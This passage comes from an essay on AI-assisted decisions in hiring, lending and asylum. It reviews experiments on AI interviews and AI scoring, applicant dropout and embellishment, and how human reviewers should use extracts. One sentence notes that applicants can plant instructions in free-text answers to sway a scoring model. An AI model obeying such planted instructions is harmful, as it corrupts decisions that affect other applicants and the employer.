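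Human review is far more efficient when reviewers have a good signal for choosing which cases to check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by the size of the bias it measured in each. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 percent for a random 5 percent. The top 1 percent alone contained about half, so reviewing the next 4 percent added little.

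A gap between two ratings is a different signal and may be weaker. The group could test it by having someone review 100 flagged and 100 unflagged applications, without telling them which are which, and comparing the number of errors in each set.

### Asking everyone the same questions

One design replaces the résumé, which applicants can arrange as they like, with answers to fixed questions such as "Describe a forecast you made, how far off it was, and what you changed afterwards." A model scores each answer on a written scale, and a fixed rule adds up the scores.

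Asking every applicant about forecasting solves the problem of the blank field. It also leaves out the choir, the street address and the page layout. However, the answers are still free text, so an applicant can plant an instruction, make a false claim or have a chatbot write them. A spoken interview makes some of this harder. Until recently, employers could afford such interviews for only a few applicants, but AI can now conduct thousands.

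*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform. An AI interviewed each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes about the skills the job required, asking follow-up questions and setting a short coding task. It then rated each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and produced a report with an overall score.

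In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw only a résumé with an automated résumé score and recruiters who also saw the AI report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and hiring managers interviewed the 108 who turned up, without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. If those who didn't turn up count as failures, 46 percent of the candidates chosen with the report passed, compared with 29 percent of those chosen without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 34 points.

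The other experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a process with or without the AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Of those shortlisted, 54 percent passed in the group with AI interviews and 34 percent in the group without. With so few finalists, that gap could be due to chance.

These results support adding structured evidence to a résumé, but they don't show that the evidence can replace it, because the recruiters were human and saw the report alongside the résumé. Passing an interview is also not the same as doing the job well. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

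The interviews seem to have helped mainly by testing candidates' claims about their skills. In the larger experiment, the AI rated about 21 percent of those who completed an interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements about whether a person had shown a skill. Aka and colleagues used past platform data to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI report raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, whose résumés were less predictive, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

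*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters and an AI voice agent followed the same interview guide, and human recruiters made every decision. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 percent received offers, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people. They were also 17 percent more likely to start the job and stay at least a month. A revised version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that the people hired were no less productive.

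Both groups had structured interviews, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the interviewer but provides little evidence about replacing documents. The AI covered the guide's topics slightly more reliably, as 42 percent of its interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39 percent of the human ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the evidence comes from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm that had supplied the data.

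### Scoring the answers

People made the selection in both of those experiments. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for the same recorded answers. About 1,000 applicants for American technology jobs answered five fixed questions. A commercial AI tool scored each answer from its transcript, and four professional evaluators scored the recordings. Both the AI and human scores were then averaged across the questions to give each candidate's final scores. The tool therefore works much like a full-text extractor followed by a fixed rule, although it's an older kind of language model, trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

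A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see who had found a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for human scores. The AI's scores for different questions correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.56, while the human evaluators' scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first. The evaluators seem to have formed an impression early and kept it, a mistake that separate scoring should prevent.

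However, neither score predicted much. The AI's score explained about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job, and finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. The shortlists also differed, with men making up 63 percent of the evaluators' top tenth and 42 percent of the AI's. Without a measure of later performance, we can't tell which shortlist was fairer.

### Applicants who drop out or embellish

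Fixed questions take up applicants' time, and many people don't finish. On micro1, 75 percent of those invited never completed the interview. Aka and colleagues estimate that in the larger experiment there, applicants spent about 53 hours in interviews for every hour the recruiters saved.

In the American experiment, 85 percent of applicants continued when they only had to click a link to confirm their interest. When invited to a live online interview with a person, 68 percent continued, though only 94 people received that invitation. When asked to record their answers, 40 percent continued. Many highly qualified applicants also dropped out, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview.

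Avery and colleagues asked about 600 other people with similar skills how they would react to such an invitation. Respondents considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and assumed that the employer had invited more applicants. An employer could keep more people by inviting fewer and telling them so. Respondents who were told that 3 percent of applicants had been invited rated their likelihood of finishing at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for those told 75 percent. Completion was also 6 percentage points higher for audio than for video.

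In the Philippine experiment, 5 percent of applicants assigned to a voice interview with the AI ended it because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults disrupted 7 percent of the interviews. But when applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI.

Applicants may also exaggerate or tailor their answers to please the interviewer, which psychologists call impression management. Alsayed cites a 2025 paper by Hickman and colleagues that compares how vulnerable self-reports, human interview ratings and AI interview ratings are to faking. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes experiments in which applicants embellished heavily for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, while human evaluators generally marked them down. Applicants exaggerated less when they were told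 how the AI would judge the interviews.

Human judgement is not a dependable remedy, though. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* notes that people detect this kind of deception with limited accuracy. Asking follow-up questions about details, such as how far off the forecast was, probably helps more than judging sincerity, and the answers give the employer facts to confirm with a referee.

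### What a reviewer adds with the extract, the text or both

A reviewer who sees only Elena's fields can check the sum and notice odd combinations, such as six years of planning work with no planning skills, but cannot tell that a diploma was misread. Reading only the résumé would let the reviewer find the diploma, but the reviewer may then repeat the faults of unstructured judgement. Avery and colleagues found that their evaluators' scores also varied with the time of day and became less predictive as the day went on.

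A reviewer who has both the full document and the structured extract can check a field against its source. The micro1 experiment with 1,108 candidates offers some evidence for combining them, since recruiters with the résumé and the report chose better finalists than those with the résumé alone. No group had only the report, so the experiment can't show what the résumé added. The report also linked to the full transcript and video, but recruiters usually didn't open them, so giving reviewers access to the original doesn't ensure that they read it. A screen that opens the résumé at the sentence quoted in the report would make the original easier to read.

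Reviewers can partly correct a biased system. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the AI's candidate recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found by searching without the AI scored 0.813. AI scores can also influence reviewers. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women, but a biased score could presumably influence evaluators just as easily. Reviewers should therefore read the evidence and give their own score on the disputed criterion before they see the system's score.

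This takes time that a budget may not allow. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led ones.

### A job screen, a loan and an asylum claim

The best combination depends on how serious a mistake would be, how many cases there are, and how much of the evidence someone can confirm. Most of the research is on hiring, so the suggestions for loans and asylum are extrapolations from it.

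| Decision | Cost of a wrong refusal | Volume | What someone can confirm | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job screen | Serious, but the person can apply elsewhere | Often hundreds or thousands per post | Degrees and past jobs, but few skills | Set questions, scores with quotations, a fixed sum |
| Loan | Serious, sometimes with other lenders available | Very high | Income, debts and payment history | Confirmed fields, with documents opened near the cutoff |
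| Asylum claim | Possibly persecution or death | Lower, with long files | Often very little | A person reads everything, and extraction only helps find passages |

For a logistics post with 1,000 applicants, the hospital group could first check a few requirements it can confirm, such as the right to work. If everyone else then spent 40 minutes on set questions, that could take applicants up to 667 hours in total. Asking only 300 would take 200 hours, but the group shouldn't choose them with a strict cutoff on résumé scores. On micro1, recruiters with the AI report chose finalists whose résumé scores were lower on average, so a strict cutoff might remove the people the questions are meant to find.

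A model can then score each answer and support the score with a quotation, and the group can check the claims of the highest-ranked applicants before inviting them. Written answers may be enough for an analyst role. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks AI voice interviews currently suit high-volume, structured roles best.

A lender has better structured data than an employer because it can confirm income and debts, and past repayment shows which fields predict default. Including prose from the application gives applicants a way to manipulate the rating, and its benefit is doubtful. Documents are still useful for correcting fields, especially when an applicant's rating is near the cutoff.

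Suppose a loan earns the lender $500 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,000 if she doesn't. Lending is profitable when the risk of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. An applicant whose fields suggest a 10 percent risk is just outside. If there is a one-in-four chance that her documents would lower the estimate to 6 percent, opening them is worth an average of

(0.94 × 500 − 0.06 × 5,000) / 4 = $42.50

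to the lender. For someone with an estimated risk of 30 percent and only a one-in-a-hundred chance of the same correction, it's worth $1.70. The lender therefore has little reason to look for errors in the second applicant's file, even if an error there has cost her the loan. She needs a right to see her fields and send in proof, whatever her distance from the cutoff.

Asylum claims meet almost none of the conditions that make structured fields useful. The state a claimant fled may hold the only records of her arrest, so trying to confirm it may be impossible or dangerous. Her account is often the main evidence, and the decisive fact may not fit any predefined field. Applying a cutoff to a rating based on structured fields would be a poor way to decide such a case, and so would letting an AI reach its own verdict without set criteria.

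Extraction can still help an official navigate a 50-page transcript, for example with a timeline in which every entry links to the claimant's own words. The official should read the transcript and record her findings before she sees the timeline, then compare the two and reread the passages where they differ. That way, the timeline can show her something she overlooked, and its omissions can't influence her first reading.

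Reading the full documents gives up most of the saving in time. The 23 minutes per case that officials saved in the Home Office pilot come to about 38 hours over 100 cases, or roughly one official's working week. If relying on summaries led to one wrongful refusal in those cases, the Home Office might have sent someone back to persecution in exchange for that week.
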